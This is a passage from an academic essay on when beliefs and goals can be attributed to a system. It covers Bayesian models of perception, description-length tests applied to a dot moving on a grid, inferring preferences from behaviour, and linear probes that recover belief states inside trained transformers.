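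Added noise separates these two as well. With an extra variance of 3, the posterior widens and the cautious person's guesses fall about 0.95 cm below those of someone with the correct prior and no special caution. The mistaken person now gives the prior a weight of 0.5, so their guesses fall 1.5 cm below. The experimenter could also change the penalties directly. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) had people reproduce time intervals drawn from flat, strongly skewed or two-peaked distributions, and also varied how an error of a given size affected the score people saw.

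Modellers must also choose how a belief turns into an answer. Marcus and Davis discuss a study in which a speaker wants to pick out a blue circle that lies between a blue square and a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects and "circle" fits one. The published model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so it predicts "circle" two thirds of the time. The observed figure was 67 per cent. But under standard decision theory, a speaker should say "circle" every time. The experimenters also had participants divide $100 between the words according to how likely they would be to use each, rather than choose one. Marcus and Davis suspect that everyone would have said "circle" if simply asked which word they would use.

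### Taking a prior to a new task

Even if the data single out one Bayesian model, people may behave as it predicts without doing Bayesian calculations. Someone who sees the target's true position after every guess could reach a slope of 0.8 by correcting each guess a little based on past errors, without ever learning how the targets are distributed. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* argues that in most experiments, people could behave optimally by following simpler procedures that have no access to priors, likelihoods or costs.

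Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, describe a process that combines two perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. They conclude that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test, and propose a stronger one, called transfer. An observer with a separate prior, likelihood and loss function should be able to carry each of them into a new situation, and so cope immediately with a new task in a familiar environment or a familiar task in a new one.

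In a transfer test for the target task, people could first learn where the targets tend to be. In a separate task with evenly spread targets, they would learn how far the experimenter's added noise shifts the flashes. The experimenter would then combine the two for the first time, without giving feedback. People with a stored prior of variance 4 and sensory noise of variance 1 should drop from a slope of 0.8 to 0.5 immediately. Those who have learned only a habit of correction will keep the slope of 0.8 until they learn from new errors. The test extends counterfactual robustness by requiring the interpretation to hold in circumstances the person has not been trained for.

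Pointing experiments show how much the results depend on which new situation is tested. In 2003, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to touch a green area on a screen while avoiding red areas that partly overlapped it, and varied what each colour was worth. In most cases the participants did as well as an ideal planner with equally unsteady hands, but the best place to aim always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When Wu and colleagues used arrangements in 2006 where the best point was far from any such line, performance fell sharply. Bowers and Davis take this as evidence that people in the earlier experiment had been following the line of symmetry.

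A reasoning puzzle raises a similar doubt. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and people have to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Most choose the A and often the 2, although the 7 could refute the rule and the 2 could not. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater showed that turning over the A and the 2 is the most informative choice if both are rare. But to fit 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from an "if" sentence, their model needed the opposite assumption, that the things mentioned are fairly common. They reply that people treat a rule differently when someone asserts it than when someone only proposes it. That may be true, but an assumption that has to change with the task can't be supported by showing that it carries over from one task to another.

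Recent timing experiments test whether people can hold two priors at once. *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors* (2026) reports on 60 people in three experiments, each of whom completed 640 trials. They saw three evenly spaced flashes and had to press a button exactly at the third. For flashes of one colour, the intervals ranged from 450 to 1,050 milliseconds and averaged 750. For the other colour, they ranged from 1,200 to 1,800 and averaged 1,500. The two colours alternated.

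Average responses can reveal whether someone has learned both priors. After an interval of 1,050 milliseconds, a person with two priors should press slightly early, because 750 is typical for the interval's colour, whereas a person who has merged everything into one bell-shaped prior centred on 1,125 should press slightly late. The study concludes that accompanying movements help people learn several priors. Similarly, the 2024 timing study finds that this learning is specific to parts of the body. An ideal observer would need only the colour, since it always shows which set of intervals applies. These findings fit badly with a general belief about how long green intervals last that any task could draw on, and better with expectations that belong to particular actions.

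### Pairs of priors and costs

Sometimes a test is most revealing when the ideal behaviour stays the same. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) look for different pairs of a prior and a cost function for which the ideal responses are identical. They call these pairs metamers, the term in colour science for different mixtures of light that look the same.

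A task described by Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, makes it easy to construct an example. People see a bar and say whether it belongs to type A or type B. A-bars are 10 cm long on average, B-bars are 12 cm, and both have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the types are equally common and both mistakes cost the same, one should answer "A" for anything shorter than 11 cm. In general, the best dividing line is:

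11 + ½ × ln(odds on A × relative cost of mistaking an A for a B)

Making A-bars three times as common moves the line to about 11.55 cm. Keeping the types equally common but making it three times as bad to mistake an A for a B moves the line to the same place, so the two situations are metamers.

An experimenter could train people with the unequal costs and then switch, without warning, to the unequal frequencies. People who had learned by trial and error to divide the bars at 11.55 cm would have no reason to change, because that is still the best line. People who work out the line from a prior and a cost would have to relearn both, probably at different speeds. If they noticed the new costs first, they would move the line to 11 cm for a while. If they noticed the new frequencies first, they would move it to about 12.1 cm, because they would count the factor of three twice. Either way, they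 would temporarily do worse than the people who had learned by trial and error. Few simple rival theories would predict this temporary mistake, and it is the kind of surprising prediction that Bowers and Davis had asked Bayesians for.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two experiments in which near-optimal behaviour had seemed to justify researchers' Bayesian explanations. In one, people judged time intervals, and the results supported the view that they combine an internal prior with an internal cost. In the other, people had to adapt their movements to rotated visual feedback, and the results did not support that view. The split result is good evidence that the claim has content when tested this way, since people's behaviour can fail the test.

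### Probabilities in the brain or only in the description

If someone passes a transfer test, their brain must keep track of both how common the stimuli are and how reliable the senses are, and one must be able to change without disturbing the other. This rules out a fixed table of responses. It is a behavioural counterpart of Chalmers's demand for separate parts, and no one could show nearly as much for the governor.

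It is less clear that these parts hold probabilities. When the distribution is a bell curve, a person needs to store only its centre and width, and can pass the test by adjusting the weights in an average. Whether those two numbers amount to a probability distribution is partly a question of definition. Distributions with two peaks, such as some that Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar used, are more informative because a centre and a width cannot describe them.

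Griffiths and colleagues describe a model in which people store examples of past events and, when something new happens, give most weight to the examples that resemble it. Common events leave more examples, so the stored examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood. If people judge similarity more loosely when the stimulus is noisy, a person with such a memory could pass the transfer test in the target task. The model does not multiply a prior by a likelihood, which Bowers and Davis regard as essential to a Bayesian process. A realist could still say that the stored examples represent the prior, since their proportions carry information about the frequencies and the person uses that information. But the experiment alone cannot show whether the brain stores examples or a curve.

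Confidence offers a further check, because a posterior also gives the probability that a judgment is right. If people use their expectations to decide what they saw, those expectations should also affect how confident they feel. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* reports an experiment in which expectations apparently did not affect confidence. This would be strange if the brain used one posterior to judge both what it saw and how confident to be, though the brain might also compute that posterior and report it badly.

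Recordings from neurons have not settled the dispute. Bowers and Davis discuss a Bayesian theory of cells that respond to more than one sense, which predicts that a cell's response to two inputs together will be no greater than the sum of its responses to each alone. Most of the cells recorded in one part of the cat's brain fit this prediction, but others respond more strongly, and the theory's proponents suggested ways to accommodate those too. Griffiths and colleagues answer that the issue is whether neurons encode only a single value, such as a direction of movement, or also how certain that value is. They cite evidence that neurons give more weight to more reliable signals. Bowers and Davis reply that in almost every theory a whole pattern of activity influences later processing, so if that is enough to make a brain Bayesian, no one disagrees that it is.

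The reply is fair against the broadest version of the claim. A narrower version would identify a particular feature of neural activity as the width of the prior, predict how that feature changes when the experimenter spreads the targets out, and predict how the person's slope would change if someone altered the feature directly. *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing* shows that a simulated circuit can reproduce the typical Bayesian pattern, in which people's timing shifts towards the average interval, but less so when they can measure the interval more reliably. This makes a neural explanation possible, but only an intervention on real neurons could show that the brain uses such a feature as its prior.

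## A dot moving on a grid: preferring the shorter description

Several of the earlier readings fit only because the interpreter had written the system's behaviour into the interpretation. The interpreter had to list the right posteriors in the rock's state mapping and the right blinks in the blinking light's imagined environment. One way to discourage this is to count the length of everything the interpreter assumes. On this proposal, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this gives a shorter description of its behaviour than a mechanical account does.

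### Dennett's bit map

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) developed the idea with pictures made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, a rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

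Dennett argues that giving each picture a name and sending only the name would not save any bits, because the naming system has to cover every possible picture, and with 900 dots the names would need as many bits as the bit map. The same argument applies to Putnam's rock. The claim that the rock's states stand for the posteriors relies on a mapping with a separate entry for each region of the rock's history, and that mapping is no shorter than a list of the posteriors.

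Dennett's example for beliefs and goals comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, a very large arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew this could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. But the rule is only a few lines long, and it predicts everything perfectly from the starting arrangement. The chess description largely saves calculation, which a count of bits does not measure.

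The same data can also contain two real patterns. One interpreter of a woman called Ella may use a simple account of her beliefs and desires that makes many errors, while another uses a longer account that makes fewer. We can compare the accounts by adding the length of each to the length of the corrections it needs, but the totals may be equal. Dennett thinks the two interpreters could then disagree even about a momentous decision of Ella's, each dismissing their own account's errors as noise, and that no deeper fact would settle who is right.

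### Twenty moves to the right

Suppose a dot moves right 20 times on a grid 25 cells wide and 4 cells high. We compare accounts of its behaviour by adding the bits needed to state each account to the bits needed to specify the moves given that account. Specifying an event with probability P takes log2(1/P) bits, so likelier events take fewer bits. If an account is 90 per cent reliable, each move it predicts correctly takes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

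| Account | Bits to state it | Bits for the 20 moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move is random | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Always moves right, 90% reliable | 2 (one of 4 directions) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Heads for a particular cell, 90% reliable | 6.6 (one of 100 cells) | 3.0 | 9.7 |

The goal passes Dennett's test, because 9.7 bits is far less than 40. It fails the stricter test of beating a mechanical account, since "always moves right" predicts the moves equally well and is shorter.

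Preferring the shorter description is Bayes' rule in another form, applied this time by the observer. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, the account with the shortest total description has the highest posterior probability. The difference of 4.6 bits makes the mechanical account 25 times as probable as the goal account. The gap narrows slightly if the observer adds up the probabilities of all 100 possible goals. If the dot started in the first column, five cells in its row are far enough to the right to explain all 20 moves, which shortens the goal account to about 7.4 bits, still longer than the mechanical account.

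### New starting points and moved walls

Now suppose that an experimenter starts the dot in a new place for each run and rearranges some walls, and the dot reaches the same cell every time. Each run takes 20 moves, with four turns, along the only shortest route. "Always moves right" no longer predicts the moves well, so we replace it with a better mechanical rule, "keeps going the same way, 90% reliable". Each turn breaks this rule and takes about 4.9 bits to encode, because the 10% chance of an exception is divided among three directions.

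| Account | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going the same way | 23.9 bits | 239 bits |
| Heads for a particular cell | 9.7 bits | 37 bits |

We only have to describe the goal once, and it then predicts the turns in every run. The mechanical rule doesn't predict the turns, so we have to describe each one separately. A table that gave a direction for every cell would also predict the turns, but listing the directions separately would take nearly 200 bits, and we would need a new table whenever the walls moved.

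### A wall that is no longer there

So far we have attributed only a goal to the dot, which might know where the walls are. To see whether attributing a belief can also shorten the description, suppose a wall in column 11 used to block every row except the top one, but the experimenter has removed it. The dot starts in the bottom row of column 10, and its target is two cells to the right. Instead of moving right twice, it goes up three cells, right two and down three, as if the wall were still there. On a second run it starts one cell higher and makes the same detour.

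If we say that the dot knows the wall has gone, we have to count part of the detour as a series of mistakes. If we say that it still believes in the wall, every move is what we would expect, but we have to specify the belief. With 25 columns and four possible gaps, there are 100 possible walls, so specifying the belief takes 6.6 bits.

| Account | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going the same way | 12.6 bits | 25.0 bits |
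| Heads for the target and knows the wall has gone | 23.0 bits | 34.4 bits |
| Heads for the target and believes in the wall | 14.5 bits | 15.6 bits |

The mechanical account is still the shortest after one run, but after two, the account that includes the false belief is shorter. For the counter of heads minus tails, adding a belief about coins only makes the description longer, because "adds one for heads and subtracts one for tails" already predicts everything the counter does.

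Counting bits also tolerates noise, which the exact consistency condition does not. For the counter that sticks once in a thousand flips, the failures add only about 11 bits per thousand flips.

But another explanation is exactly as long as the false belief. The dot may know that the wall has gone and prefer to cross column 11 in the top row. Specifying this preference also requires choosing one of 25 columns and one of four rows, and a strong enough preference produces the same moves.

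### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of goals with mechanical rules into a working method. They call a system a device if we describe directly how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe what it is trying to achieve. Their method takes an average of how probable the observed behaviour is under many device descriptions, and a similar average for agents. Giving the two families equal prior probabilities, it then applies Bayes' rule:

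P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A and D are the average probabilities of the behaviour under the agent and device descriptions.

They tested this with a yellow triangle on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device family, the triangle's next move depends only on what is directly in front of it and on its last move, which gives 24 possible situations. The method allows any mixture of responses in each situation and averages over all of them. In the agent family, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes one of the best moves towards it. Its error rate is unknown, so the method averages over that too.

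Orseau and colleagues made the triangle follow various paths and reported how improbable each path was under the two families. Converted to bits, their results are:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 120.5 | 103.9 |
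| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The results mostly agree with common sense. Even the inefficient route counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would be unlikely to lead there. The agent description of the path that changed direction uses a version of the agent family that can switch goals. Without it, the description would have been 132.9 bits long, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

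The random path shows a weakness in comparing only two families. The method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But the bit map, a plain list of the 100 random moves, takes 200 bits. Both descriptions are longer than that, so neither captures a pattern by Dennett's test. An observer therefore needs "neither" as an option.

We also learn little about belief from these experiments, because every agent in them knows the map. The general method allows an agent to start with an imperfect model of its surroundings and update it by Bayes' rule, but testing that part would need a case like the missing wall.

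### Which mechanical accounts to allow

The triangle's device family cannot respond to the triangle's position. If it could, it would include tables that give a direction for each cell, and some journeys to a balloon might look mechanical. The choice of goals matters just as much. In the first example, a goal took 6.6 bits to specify because the target could be any of 100 cells. If only four cells contained balloons and we allowed only those as targets, a goal would take 2 bits, the same as a direction. If one of those balloons lay straight ahead of the dot, "heads for that balloon" would then be as short a description as "always moves right".

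We could avoid such choices by allowing every device that a computer program can describe and treating shorter programs as more probable. But some of these programs contain a planner, a procedure that works out how to reach a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed amount of extra length, the length of a program that turns goals into actions. The goal description's advantage over the best mechanical one therefore never exceeds that amount, however long we watch the dot.

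This is less damaging than it looks, because a mechanical account of the dot that contains a target, a map with a wall in the wrong place and a route planner is closer to an explanation of how the dot could have a goal and a false belief than to a rival to the claim that it has them. The comparison is informative when the mechanical account has no such parts. For example, Newton's laws describe the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. Orseau and colleagues put a thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network in the go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is at the other extreme. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

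Another option is to penalise programs for running time as well as length. A device that imitates an agent then incurs a large penalty, but the agent description incurs none for its planning. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for instance, counting the length of each goal twice, but we can't tell from the triangle's behaviour that twice is the right number. They accept that their probabilities are subjective and depend partly on what the observer already knows.

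### Which language to count in

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The figures for the dot assume that stating "take the shortest route" adds no bits. If it adds 50, the goal account needs 59.7 bits for the first run with moved walls, against 23.9 for "keeps going the same way". But the mechanical account needs about 21 bits more on every run, so the goal account is shorter from the third run on.

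The length of a thing's shortest description differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the languages. If two accounts of a system keep making different predictions, enough data will outweigh that difference. But if they predict the same behaviour, more data never helps, and the choice of language may decide which account is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) observe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one could design a language in which a favoured account is a single symbol and all the others are extremely long. There is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language that would exclude one like this.

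### Degenerate goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a reward function, which specifies what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. The difficulty is that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. One might hope that preferring simple combinations would solve this, but they show that some absurd combinations are very simple. Applied to a dot that reliably takes the shortest route to its target, they are:

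- The dot wants nothing, and its planner produces the same moves whatever it wants.
- The dot wants only to make whichever move it actually makes, and always takes the most rewarding move available.
- The dot hates making those moves, and always takes the move it hates most.

None of these absurd combinations of reward and planner can be much longer than the shortest possible account. Any combination lets us work out the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and each absurd combination consists of that description and a few extra words. The combination in which the dot always gets what it wants corresponds to the theory that people never make mistakes. Armstrong has described this theory in a talk as typical of the simplest explanations of human behaviour.

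The dot's moves also fit an account in which it wants to avoid its target and plans as badly as possible. This account reverses both the reward and the planner of the sensible one, so it predicts the same moves, and its description is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a product, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do not prove this claim, and their argument has a gap, because any complete description of the person's behaviour has to include these effects too. The sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, as it plausibly is for the dot. The absurd accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain it. But the difference could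 be only a few bits, and it would depend on the description language. The mirror image is a problem even if their claim is false.

### The same problem for beliefs

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) extends the result to beliefs. Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we could not separate their preferences, beliefs and biases from that alone.

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, the same action is rational under two opposite sets of beliefs and goals. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may have judged from the cards that she would probably win, and called because she wants the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, and called because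 she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

The consistency condition does not prevent such reversals. Someone interpreting the lamp attached to the counter can swap the two coins' likelihoods and prior probabilities, and reward wrong guesses instead of right ones, with the penalties swapped to match. This reverses the attributed belief in every state, but each update still obeys Bayes' rule and the lamp behaves exactly as before. The reversed reading takes only a few more bits to state.

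Even when the broad goal is clear, its details may not be. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how we could distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. If we prefer shorter descriptions, we attribute only the wish to win unless the extra detail improves prediction. That is a sensible default, but the player might still have the more detailed goal.

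### Limits on time and memory

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also counting how long the accounts take to run would not rule out the absurd ones. A planner that ignores all goals takes no longer to run than the rule for the dot's behaviour. The account in which the dot wants only to make its own moves seems slower, because the planner has to check each possible move against that rule. But if the planner has access to the program that defines the reward, it can detect this special case and run the rule once.

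Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd combinations in their original form, but using one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still satisfy the requirement. It also would not exclude the mirror image, whose goal and planner are as close in complexity as those of the sensible account.

Limits on memory are more useful for ruling out mechanical accounts than for ruling out absurd goals. If each of the 100 cells can contain a wall or be empty, there are about 10^30 possible arrangements. A device that copes with arbitrary new arrangements but can store only a few thousand bits cannot be looking up a separate answer for each, so it must calculate its moves from the current arrangement. A limited memory is therefore evidence that the dot has something like a route planner inside, but we can't use it to determine whether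 the dot is trying to reach its target or trying to avoid it and doing so badly.

### Assumptions about how agents are built

Looking inside the system might tell us more. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency, because systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading Alice's decision procedure. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low, she wants him to win. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and a brain has no labels, so the interpreter again has to decide what an internal state stands for.

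Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot supply the "normative assumptions" we need about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong considers how many a machine would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let it interpret everything people have written about their own minds and learn the rest from those writings. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, and a machine without a basic grasp of these categories would treat psychology papers only as more human behaviour to predict.

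We can test whether the dot detours because of a belief or a preference if we make the modest assumption that evidence about walls changes beliefs about walls but not preferences. The experimenter pushes the dot through the place where the wall used to be and puts it back at the start. If it now goes straight to the target, it had believed the wall was still there. If it still makes the detour, it probably likes the top row, or it failed to learn from the push. An account on which the dot updates its beliefs predicts the switch to the direct route without a special exception. We could instead explain the switch by a preference for the top row that disappears after a push through column 11, but that exception takes extra bits to state.

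## Trained neural networks: beliefs recovered by a fitted map

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas an experimenter can push the dot around but cannot look at its map. They can also choose the network's training data, so they know which beliefs an ideal predictor would hold. Typically, they generate sequences from a known random process, train a network to predict the next symbol, and calculate the correct posterior after each symbol. They then fit a map, called a probe, from the network's internal activity to those posteriors. The probe is a state mapping, but researchers estimate it from data, and it can fail on sequences they did not use to fit it.

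### A process with three hidden states

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main process has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each. It then prints A, B or C. Each state prints its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who sees only the letters has to infer the state by filtering, because the state can change between letters.

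| Letters so far | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

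Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to predict the next letter. The network never received the hidden states or the posteriors. At each letter, its activity in a given layer consists of 64 numbers. They used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that make this approximation as close as possible:

belief ≈ W × activity + c

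Through this map, the activity in the last layer reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The design takes most of the choices away from the interpreter. The prior, the likelihood and the rule for how the hidden state changes all come from the process that produced the training data. The network can still be wrong, because when given sequences from a different process, it may go on predicting as if they came from the old one. The state mapping is also compact, whereas the one for Putnam's rock needed a separate entry for every region of its history. Two of the probabilities determine the third, so the probe has 2 × 65 = 130 free numbers for the 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight letters.

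### Maps that can fit anything

This advantage disappears if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. A transformer's activity usually differs at least slightly for every sequence it receives, as the scratches on the tally stone do. A lookup table could therefore assign each pattern of activity the posterior for its sequence, under any model, whether or not the network had been trained.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about algorithms. If every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and some further conditions hold, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The match also predicts what the network does when researchers replace part of its activity on one input with activity from another. Such interventions are therefore not enough to test an unrestricted map, because the map also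 determines which part of the activity to replace.

Their experiments found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a sufficiently complex map matched the model almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task at every stage, even before training. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit the map. Similarly, in transfer tests on people, a habit learned in one situation fails in another.

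A powerful decoder may therefore compute the posterior on its own from whatever information about the input the network has kept. Restricting the decoder to a linear map limits how much it can compute. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of linear maps tracked the network's own performance more closely than the success of more powerful maps did, though not exactly. Requiring a linear map is also less strict than Chalmers's demand for separate physical parts, because a decoded belief can be spread across all 64 numbers.

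A network may not store its beliefs linearly. Geiger and colleagues report that critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive, and that some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Finding a linear representation is therefore a discovery about the trained network, but a linear probe can fail even when the network has the information.

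### Random labels and untrained networks

Linear maps can also be too flexible. If a network has 4,096 numbers at each position and the researcher fits the probe to only 1,000 positions, the probe can usually match any set of beliefs at those positions. Two standard checks for this are testing the probe on new data and fitting it to beliefs that have been shuffled across inputs.

Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs and found a similar error on the remaining 80 per cent. When they fitted it to shuffled beliefs, it mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, the best guess when activity carries no information about the labels. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually while the error fell.

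Neither check shows that training produced the information, because even random weights preserve some information about the input. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design. The hidden process had four states and six visible symbols, and in the three cases tested the symbols revealed the state clearly, moderately or hardly at all. Probes on the trained networks recovered the posteriors well by the usual measure, R² (the share of the variation that a map accounts for), with values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 respectively. But probes on untrained networks were about as accurate, and so were probes that used only the last four symbols. The table gives the divergence between the decoded beliefs and the correct ones, which is zero for a perfect match.

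| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hardly at all | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The posterior in these processes depends mostly on the last few symbols, and a linear map can recover those from a network with random weights. Shai and colleagues' process is a harder test because each symbol influences the belief for longer. Without further evidence, that influence is multiplied by 0.85 at each step, compared with about 0.65 in X's main process. This may be why training made a visible difference in Shai and colleagues' experiment and almost none in X's. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of learned beliefs unless an untrained network scores much lower.

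### Changing the decoded belief

Researchers can also change the activity so that the probe reads a different belief, then check whether the network's predictions change to match.

In the three-state process, if the current state is known to be the first, the next letter is A with a probability of about 0.77. This is the sum of the probability of staying in that state and printing A (0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765) and the probability of moving to another state and printing A (0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075). If someone sets the decoded belief to 100% on the first state, the network should give A a probability of about 0.77.

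In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on Shai and colleagues' network. They compared an ordinary linear probe with one fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As a benchmark, they searched directly for the directions in the network's activity that best controlled its predictions.

| Method | Error in the decoded belief | Error in the predictions after the change |
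|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the beliefs best, but changing activity along the probe's directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Testing on held-out data did not reveal this problem, because the ordinary probe still decoded the beliefs about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe.

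The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. For each independent direction in the activity, the weight is:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + penalty)

Suppose the activity along one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the belief of 0.3, while the activity along another has a variance of only 0.00000001 and a covariance of 0.000001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on the two directions are 0.3 and 100. Moving the activity by 0.003 along the second direction then raises the decoded probability by 0.3, even though the network may not use that direction at all. A penalty of 0.001 reduces the second weight to about 0.001 and leaves the first almost unchanged. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

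Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's penalty by checking which value gave the best control, so the probe did not rely on decoding alone. They also changed the activity just before the network's output. Their result shows that the output depends on the decoded quantity, but it does not show that the network would carry a changed belief forward and update it when the next letter arrives.

Interventions can succeed even where decoding shows no benefit from training. X replaced a network's activity with the average activity for a chosen hidden state. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, this reduced the divergence from the correct prediction from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the symbols hardly revealed the state, swapping activity between inputs had almost no effect.

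### Beliefs that leave the next prediction unchanged

In the three-state process, a linear formula converts the belief into the probabilities of the next letter and back. A probe therefore can't show whether the network represents the hidden state or only the probabilities of the next letter. Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which repeatedly prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network has to retain the first to predict the third.

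An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same next prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs in the network with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95, but only 0.31 when they compared them with the distances between next predictions. The network had evidently kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output. However, the probe recovered these distinctions only when it used the activity of all the layers together, which gave it more input variables.

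### Adding corrections instead of multiplying probabilities

Bayes' rule takes the letters in order and multiplies each new likelihood by the current belief. A transformer instead uses attention, an operation that adds up contributions from all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best sum of separate contributions would look like:

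belief after attention = prior + sum of (belief given one letter alone − prior)

In one of their examples, the process moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15, and each state prints its own letter with probability 0.6. The formula gives these probabilities for the first state:

| Letters so far | Sum of separate corrections | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
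| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |

The sum gives repeated evidence too much weight because each correction ignores the other letters. In one-layer networks, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal this formula predicts appears immediately after attention. A later part of the layer then transformed it into the fractal of exact posteriors, though they do not have a full mathematical explanation of that step.

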